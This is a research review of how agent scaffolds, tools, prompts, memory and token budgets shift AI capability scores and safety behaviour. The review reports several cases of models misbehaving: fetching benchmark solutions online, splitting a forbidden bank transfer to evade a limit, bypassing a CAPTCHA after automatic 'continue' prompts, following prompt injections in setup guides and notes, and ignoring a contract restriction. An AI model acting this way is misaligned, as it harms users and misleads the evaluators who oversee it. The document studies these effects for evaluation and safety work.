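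Repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancelled out, so pass rates moved less. On a set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han made twelve comparisons between two scaffolds running the same model. In eight, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

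Small studies can easily miss a real effect or report a false one. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, one run was misleading. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores with the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

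Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks, once each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was close to statistically significant. These figures are approximate, because the paper's count of solved tasks implies a largest gap of 10 points, not 8. Both papers suggest that competent coding scaffolds usually perform about equally well.

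Routine scaffold updates may matter even less. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain on a fixed model, though token use nearly doubled. In Liu and Han's own tests, the newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks when run with a year-old release of Claude Code.

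### Orchestration

Starace's experiment had a larger effect to report. It used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and ran five models in three scaffolds with three attempts per question. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop, Planner-Actor-Rater (which adds a planner and a rater) and a planner-then-executor design that plans only once. At Level 2, the harder of the two levels tested, the models answered these shares of attempts correctly:

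| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The paper's headline figure is a gap of 28 points for Opus, twice what the table shows, because the table counts 314 failed attempts as wrong answers. These attempts, all in the two planning scaffolds, failed after Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. Without them, Opus scores 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and still 56% with ReAct.

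Counting the faulted attempts as wrong attributes Anthropic's error to the scaffold. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That assumption may be wrong, because the fault tended to occur after the software had cut earlier web results from a long history, and long histories may be more common with hard questions. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

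ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so even that gap is not purely an effect of orchestration. Starace says that only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of structure. In that comparison, Opus differs by 4 points in the table, or by 1 point without the faulted attempts. Gemini scores 11 points higher with the simpler plan-then-execute design, and Haiku scores 20 points lower.

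The study's best-known result, a failed prediction, relies on comparisons with ReAct, which has different tools from the planning scaffolds. Starace had registered in advance a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data seemed to show the opposite at Level 2, where Opus gained the most from the planning scaffolds. When the tools are the same, changing the scaffold affects the results of Haiku, the weakest of the five models, the most and hardly affects those of Opus.

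Other evidence is also split on whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on the rate of full-credit answers (+0.16). An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is too capable for its scaffold to matter.

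Small rules in the control loop can have large effects. With the model Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because of how it handles responses that reach the maximum length. Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, and 34 of its runs ended at that point, 33 of them in failure. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase is consistent with this explanation but was not statistically significant.

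Another such rule limits how long a command can run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in two scaffolds it wrote a script that made the image editor hang. The openJuiwen scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then diagnosed the problem, checked the image and passed. The PI scaffold has no default time limit, so Kimi received no further output and failed when its 40 minutes ran out. Anyone who saw only the PI run might conclude that Kimi could not do the task.

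Very small models seem to depend on such rules most. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. One of these models scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. That comparison favors Mingbird, because its own designers ran the test and the other scaffolds were meant for larger models. In those scaffolds, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although each was allowed at least ninety. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only one group of features. Mingbird checks that the promised files exist and work before it marks a task as finished. Switching off five of its six completion checks lowered scores by 0.152 on the same scale (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246).

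### Tools and prompts

The effect of a tool depends on what the model can do without it. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, removed its shell, the tool for running commands. Neither change altered Opus 5's score by more than one task out of 45. Presumably the model did the same work another way, since a shell can also edit files.

In early runs with internet access, however, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from GitHub, where the software's developers had posted it. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network, so their pass rates are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a scaffold that adds browsing. The tools that most need checking are those that give a model information or access it had no other way to get, as browsing did for o3's factual answers.

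The evidence on prompts comes mostly from question-answering tests, where wording and format can matter a great deal. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,679 questions under 26 configurations that differed in prompt format and scoring rule. Four models came first in at least one configuration. The two that won most often led by at least 7 and 10 questions respectively whenever they came first, so not all the wins were near ties. However, some of the largest changes came from the scoring rule and so reflect the test more than the prompt.

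Merely adding an instruction seems to do less for agents. When Mingbird's completion checks were off, giving the model the same instruction in words did not close the gap. Li and colleagues tested Kimi on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems. On 54 of them, openJiuwen prompted the model to check every requirement before finishing. In the pairs of runs the researchers read closely, this prompt never decided the outcome. In one, Kimi repeated its own faulty check for seven more turns and again declared the work perfect.

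But a single automatic message from a scaffold can occasionally decide a run. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, met a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) during another task, and in three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, and the model scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent "Continue working on the original task". After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. This is a gain in measured capability, but also a change in behaviour that a safety team would want to know about. openJiuwen sent the message on only 9 of 120 tasks, and the CAPTCHA task was the only one where it turned failure in both other scaffolds into success.

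### What the model remembers

Memory produced the clearest large effects on a frontier model in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, reports scores in two setups, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard setup carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

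GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

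These two setups followed a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which at the time discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributed much of the shortfall to this and to the way the setup dropped old context. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long histories, and its products run them that way. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly.

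Both positions make sense, because a common setup is useful for comparing models, while the score with a product's own memory is the relevant one for decisions about releasing that product. An evaluator who had tested GPT-6.2 Astra only in the common setup would have missed about 30 points of capability that OpenAI's customers could use.

### Effort

Effort is the easiest part of a scaffold for an operator to change, often by editing one number. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models with a wide range of token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, the models solved about 8% of tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. AISI also tested the models on a simulated network that would take a human expert about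 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Giving the same model more tokens can raise an estimate of its capability severalfold. AISI estimated the length, in human time, of cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% success. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research's estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex, which counts human time in a similar way, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the token limit rose from 2 million to 10 million.

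According to AISI, a low token limit is especially misleading about dangerous work because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may seem to have reached the limit of its ability when it has only run out of tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a limit that was generous a year ago may now hide a lot of capability.

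Some studies found much smaller effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) varied several settings on cyber tasks and found that most had no substantial effect. For one anonymous model, a much larger token limit brought a negligible improvement on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) found that success on Cybench rose with budget, though much more for some models than for others. On a test of defensive security work, a larger budget made no meaningful difference, and the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models.

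Differences between the models probably explain part of this conflict, given AISI's finding about newer ones, but the token limits may explain more. The January study used 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, while AISI found that models solved some tasks only with 10 million or more. The type of task also matters. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and it thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that flat results may mean either that extra computing doesn't help or that the test gave the model no way to use it.

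Scaffolds differ in how many tokens they use, as well as in how many they allow. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold, and solved at most a few more tasks. OpenCode had no turn limit and Goose had a limit of 40, but most OpenCode runs stayed below 40 turns. Liu and Han found that costs on one model differed by three to four times between scaffolds, with no detectable gain in passes. Much of the expense comes from sending the same text repeatedly. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

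Keeping the token limit fixed while changing the scaffold can make scores misleading, because the same 2 million tokens may cover far fewer steps in the new scaffold. A lower score could then mean that the model ran out of tokens early, and a higher score could mean that the old scaffold had been wasting them.

### Fit between model and scaffold

No scaffold in these studies was best for every model. OpenCode, which did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, was the best of Liu and Han's three scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. It passed 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. Li and colleagues, who give the most detailed explanation of why such pairings work, found that models started almost all repairs themselves, so the outcome often depended on whether the scaffold returned an error in a form the model could use.

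PI has no default time limit on commands, but GPT-6 Astra rarely needs one because it sets its own on more than half of its commands there. It scored best in PI on two of the three benchmarks. Kimi K3 often makes malformed tool calls. OpenHands ends a run after the same action fails repeatedly. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command with a part missing. Kimi avoided this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and scored best there on all three benchmarks.

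Training can also fit a model to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less. The CORE-Bench team suspected that Claude was similarly fitted to Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% in that scaffold, although the older Sonnet 4 also rose, from 33% to 47%.

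Li and colleagues' results suggest that a company's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its models, so an evaluator can't safely test only that scaffold and treat the result as a ceiling. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the differences were small, and each task counted only once, so some scaffolds may have come out best by chance.

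The best scaffold also changed with the task, differing between benchmarks for four of Li and colleagues' five models. Within a single benchmark, Liu and Han found that OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrank to under 2 points on the 445 other tasks. A new scaffold that makes no difference on ordinary coding may still change results on a cyber test, and vice versa.

### Whether model rankings survive

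If scaffolds raised or lowered every model by the same amount, an evaluator could at least trust the order. Li and colleagues report a striking failure of this hope. These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, out of 63, that two leading models solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
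| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

The researchers counted one run per task, so chance could explain some of these differences. A rough calculation that treats the scores as independent puts Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands at less than one standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is weak evidence that Claude is really better there. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points between OpenHands and PI. That is about three standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the gap depends on the scaffold. The researchers can't say which part of the scaffold caused the shift, because they did not match every tool and budget and they scored interrupted connections as failures.

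*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) examines another reversal, between a Qwen model and a Nemotron model, when the scaffold changes from mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent. Its statistical model does not cover variation between repeated runs.

A 2026 study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, supports the other side. According to Starace's summary, changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the order of the models stayed stable. Liu and Han's results also suggest that the model has more influence, since swapping it changed twice as many outcomes as swapping the scaffold. They cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold.

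These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the overall order of 70 configurations from weak to strong can hold even if many neighbours swap ranks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are neighbours near the top. Starace's data show both patterns. If one counts the faulted attempts as wrong, Opus ranks third of five at Level 2 in every scaffold. If one excludes those attempts, it ranks third with ReAct and first with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Haiku is last throughout.

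An old evaluation can still support the claim that one model is far weaker than another. It is much weaker evidence that a new model is no more capable than a close rival already on the market, because changing the scaffold can reverse their ranking.

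## How far a new scaffold moves safety behaviour

A company that changes a scaffold to make its product more capable will probably notice a drop in capability, but it may not notice if the model starts to flatter users more or refuse fewer harmful requests. Gringras looked for such changes in six leading models, using the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered the same questions through direct calls and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a critic that reviews a draft, and map-reduce delegation.

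The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for belief in common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The paper's October 2026 revision reports 60,112 scored responses. Its figures differ from those in earlier versions, one of which detected refusals by keyword. That method would have reversed two of the paper's secondary findings.

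Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses to direct calls were safe. The ReAct loop scored 75.1% and the critic 75.0%. Both drops were smaller than the 2 percentage points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct calls (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The first two scaffolds probably changed so little because the model still worked from the whole question. The ReAct loop also had only three tools (a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself), and models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, the loop was a single call with a longer prompt, so the result is weak evidence about a ReAct agent with a browser or a terminal.

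The critic also had larger effects on individual benchmarks than its small average suggests. On BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points. A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions matter more than the extra calls. Gringras ran 300 questions from each benchmark through chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully the prompts warned about bias or misconceptions. With the mildest bias warnings, BBQ accuracy moved by less than 4 points for every model. With the most forceful warnings, it fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22 for Mistral Large 2. Much of the loss came from models answering "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. The most forceful warnings about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, in one case by 18.7 points.

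### Lost answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold handled such questions badly because most workers weren't given the answer options. Gringras logged the calls for 150 runs. The options appeared in 75 of the prompts that asked the model to write sub-questions, but in only 0, 3 and 5 of the prompts to the first, second and third workers. The final call included the options, but the model had to choose among them using worker answers mostly written without them.

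To check whether this caused the loss, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. These are the numbers of safe or correct answers:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
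| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. A smaller test also suggests that showing workers more of the question reduces the loss. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in a version built with LangChain, a common agent framework, where the workers also saw the original question.

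When five models answered the same questions in open-ended form, with no options to choose from, their scores rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. Even so, a scaffold that changes the form of a question can change a safety score by more than most of the effects evaluators look for.

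Few users ask multiple-choice questions, so a product that uses map-reduce for ordinary requests may not suffer this loss. But it could lose other parts of a request in the same way. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and adds that nobody outside the firm may see it, the worker that emails the summary must receive that restriction.

### Opposite effects on different models

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce shifted two models sharply in opposite directions, so the average share of responses that resisted the user's opinion barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%. Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models with usable data each moved by less than 5 points.

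Part of Llama 4's gain may not reflect a real drop in sycophancy, because a scaffold that only made answers more random would also raise a score as low as 11%. Opus's loss needs another explanation. Gringras found that the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions on half of the questions with Opus and a quarter with Llama 4. Across the five models, 74.6% of answers were sycophantic when this happened and 60.3% when it did not. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the correlation does not show that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

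A single benchmark score can also hide opposite changes. Map-reduce improved the average score on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful requests, down from 94.4%, a drop that a safety team would want to see separately.

These benchmarks measure proxies for safety. Gringras did not test whether a scaffold makes a model more likely to deceive its operators or help with a cyberattack. The method also has a conflict of interest, since Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was one of the models tested. With Opus's results excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

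### Adding tools

None of Gringras's main scaffolds let a model do anything outside the conversation. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models with and without a tool for moving money in a simulated bank. The rules allowed no transfer above $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer to correct an internal error. The model declined because of the limit when it didn't have the tool, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it did.

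Across 1,500 runs, how often models broke the rules when they had tools depended heavily on the wording of the request. Llama 3.1 70B broke them on 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones, but on only 12% of requests that described an emergency. Mistral 7B broke them on none of the plain requests and 76% of the ambiguous ones.

The paper's abstract compares these rates with perfect compliance in text. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tools, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so its rate is zero by design. Such a model can still recommend a forbidden transfer. Llama never did, but Mistral broke the rules in its text responses to 18% of the emergency requests, the same rate as with tools.

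The study also reports that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of requests involving arithmetic but completed one in 41%, and concludes that blocking hides how often agents try. Blocked attempts are indeed evidence about the model, but the gap between these two figures could come from the test's design, because the simulated bank blocked transfers in half of the runs. Any model that tried equally often with and without blocking would complete half as many violations as it attempted.

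Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made a fairer comparison. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, health care, education and law, and put each to a model as ordinary chat and again with five tools available. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or left out a required approval. The main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat and asks how many of those led to an unsafe call:

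| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |

The chat refusal rate did not reliably predict behaviour with tools. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's low figure partly reflects how rarely it used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama.

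The two versions differed in wording as well as in tools, because the requests with tools named them explicitly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording. They never executed the tool calls, so nobody knows which would have succeeded. False alarms explain little of the result, because the rules flagged at most 3.4% of harmless runs.

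Both studies used enough runs to show that the models they tested behave differently with tools, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a current product. They tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, and no leading commercial models. The bank simulation covers one task with one main rule.

### How a scaffold describes its tools

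A scaffold has to tell the model what its tools are, usually in JSON, a structured format that software can parse. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that this format can itself weaken refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot, but 3% of the same requests when the prompt also contained an agent role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools.

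To find out which addition was responsible, they measured a pattern in the model's internal activity that is normally stronger for harmful requests. In chat, the pattern was stronger for a randomly chosen harmful request than for a harmless one 93% of the time. Adding the role and the instructions lowered this to 89%, and adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 74%. Padding the chat prompt to the same length had almost no effect.

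Pan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning, which brought the figure back to 89%. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense brought it only to 78%, so the format seems to matter more than the content. They suggest that training may have taught models to treat the JSON format as a cue to act. Two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B, showed a similar pattern.

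The evidence for stronger models is less consistent. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that asks the model to judge each request before acting on it, and compared a version that describes the tools in JSON with one that uses plain text. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks, plain text raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 6% to 72% and Qwen3-8B's from 37% to 73%. Gemini 3.1 Flash's rate rose by only 9 points, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 66% with JSON to 57% with plain text. An engineer who reformats tool descriptions may therefore change a small model's behaviour greatly, while the effect on a larger one is hard to predict.

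### Web retrieval

A browsing tool adds outside text to what the model reads, and that text can weaken refusals even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests, with and without the address of a related web page to fetch. The share of harmful responses rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one.

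Pages that supported the request increased harm the most, but pages that argued against it also increased harm, so harmful information in the pages doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with a page of warnings or counterarguments, and 1.72 with a page on an unrelated subject. When given a page for fire wardens about evacuations, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a bomb threat that it had otherwise refused to write. Nawal and colleagues think that a relevant page prompts the model to use harmful knowledge it already has. When they masked the subject's keywords in such pages, the model refused again.

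The order of steps also mattered. The average score was 2.44 when the model fetched the page in response to a harmless message and received the harmful request afterwards, and 2.66 when both came in one message. A developer could make this kind of change for speed without thinking of it as a safety matter.

The eight models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Among commercial models, the pages of warnings raised the average score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also supplied the page address, so the results don't show how often an agent would find such a page by searching.

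### Early and late in a session

Most agent safety tests start with the harmful request. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) show in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that agents are least safe at the start of a session. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance or listing files. Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely on 6% of the requests at the start, 39% after one task and 58% after 20. Gemma 4 26B, the safest model, rose from 83% to 92%.

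Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the history to see what caused the improvement. Safety still rose when they kept the earlier requests but substituted stock phrases for the agent's replies, so the requests seem to matter more than the agent's responses to them. But in separate tests of ordinary tool use, most models performed worse after such stock replies, apparently because they had started answering in words instead of using tools. Some of the extra safety may therefore have come from agents that had stopped acting. With genuine replies, ordinary performance stayed about the same.

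A safety instruction in the system prompt helped at every point in the session but did not eliminate the gap. The researchers tested no commercial models, partly because of the cost, but their results suggest that a company could make an agent less safe by starting a fresh session for each task, even if the prompts and tools stayed the same. Map-reduce workers also start without a history.

Condensing the history of a long session can also remove a safety instruction. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which this led an agent to delete hundreds of emails.

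### Agents that are safe because they can do little

ClawsBench directly measures a general problem with agent safety scores that Command R's results suggested. Li, Choe and colleagues built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. They wrote 44 tasks, 24 of which gave the agent a chance to do damage, such as by sending confidential files to an outsider. They then switched two parts of the scaffold on and off. One was a set of "skills", files that explain how to operate each service. The other was a general prompt with five safety rules and five rules for getting work done.

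In the OpenClaw scaffold with neither part, six models completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of the risky ones. With both parts, they completed 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of the risky ones. Unsafe rates were low in the bare scaffold because the agents mostly could not work out how to use the services. Claude Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions there, but it completed none of the risky tasks safely. With both parts, it completed 50% of them safely and acted unsafely in 23%.

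A safety evaluation in the bare scaffold would have made all six models look almost harmless. An upgrade that only added documentation would then have invalidated that result, even though the models and their permissions had not changed.

Skills alone tended to raise the unsafe rate, and adding the general prompt counteracted this, though not reliably. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold, agents acted unsafely in 48% of risky runs with skills alone and 33% with both skills and the prompt. With the same model in OpenClaw, the rate was 18% with skills alone and 23% with both. Only five of the eleven pairings of model and scaffold had every combination of skills and prompt. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 24 risky tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 23% rate runs from 11% to 35%.

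One of the safety rules, which required agents to reject instructions hidden in the material they were working on, contributed to a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a legal review that said not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. It recognised the restriction but classified it as a hidden instruction and changed all five contracts.

### The same attacks in three scaffolds

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, provide the best comparison of complete scaffolds with recent models. Each of their 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary job and puts a prompt injection in something it will read, such as a setup guide, a plugin or a stored note. Four models went through every case three times in each of three scaffolds. The attacks succeeded in these shares of runs:

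| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. A general inability to complete tasks can't explain the gap, because the model finished at least 92% of its ordinary tasks in all three scaffolds. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the standard deviation between repeats was at most 4.5 points. The model that looks safest also changes with the scaffold. It is GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 in the other two.

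Noticing an attack did not reliably stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 54.7%. In at least 46.9% of runs, then, the model identified a risk and was still compromised. A safety team that monitors an agent's warnings could therefore overestimate how safe the agent is.

The three scaffolds differ in their tools, permissions, memory and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference. Bai and colleagues also used only GPT-5.4 to judge the outcomes. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 only in OpenClaw, where attacks succeeded in 76% and 48% of runs respectively. Being a strong model was evidently not enough protection, but it is unknown how much a different scaffold would have helped these two.

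ClawsBench found smaller differences between some scaffolds. With skills and the general prompt on, the unsafe rates in Claude Code and Codex were within 3 points of those in OpenClaw. The two benchmarks' results may differ because ClawsBench gave every scaffold the same skills and rules, which would make the scaffolds more alike. ClawsBench also had few risky tasks, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

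### Grok in July 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory of a prompt change altering a model's behaviour comes from xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised four days later from Grok's account. It blamed an update to code that runs before the model receives a post, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The update had accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for about 16 hours.

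xAI said that it had then run experiments on the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hate speech from earlier in a thread.

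The explanation is plausible, but it comes from xAI itself, which published no rates from before and after the update. The cause is also harder to identify because xAI made a second edit at about the same time. It added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and removed that line on 8 July.

An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly, so a quick test on ordinary posts would probably have missed the problem. According to xAI, the prompt change was also accidental, so a company that reviews only deliberate prompt edits would not have caught it.

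### Which effects are well supported

The evidence of an effect is strongest for changes to what the model reads about its task, to its instructions, or to the whole scaffold. Most of the other effects are real in the models tested but may be much smaller in leading models.

| Change to the scaffold | Effect on behaviour | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation that hides part of the task | Lower average scores, with opposite effects on some models | Good for multiple-choice tests: six leading models (Gringras) |
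| A loop or critic that keeps the whole question | Less than 2 points on average, more on single benchmarks | Good, but only without outside tools (Gringras) |
| New instructions for the model or a critic | Large, in either direction | Good: several experiments and the Grok case |
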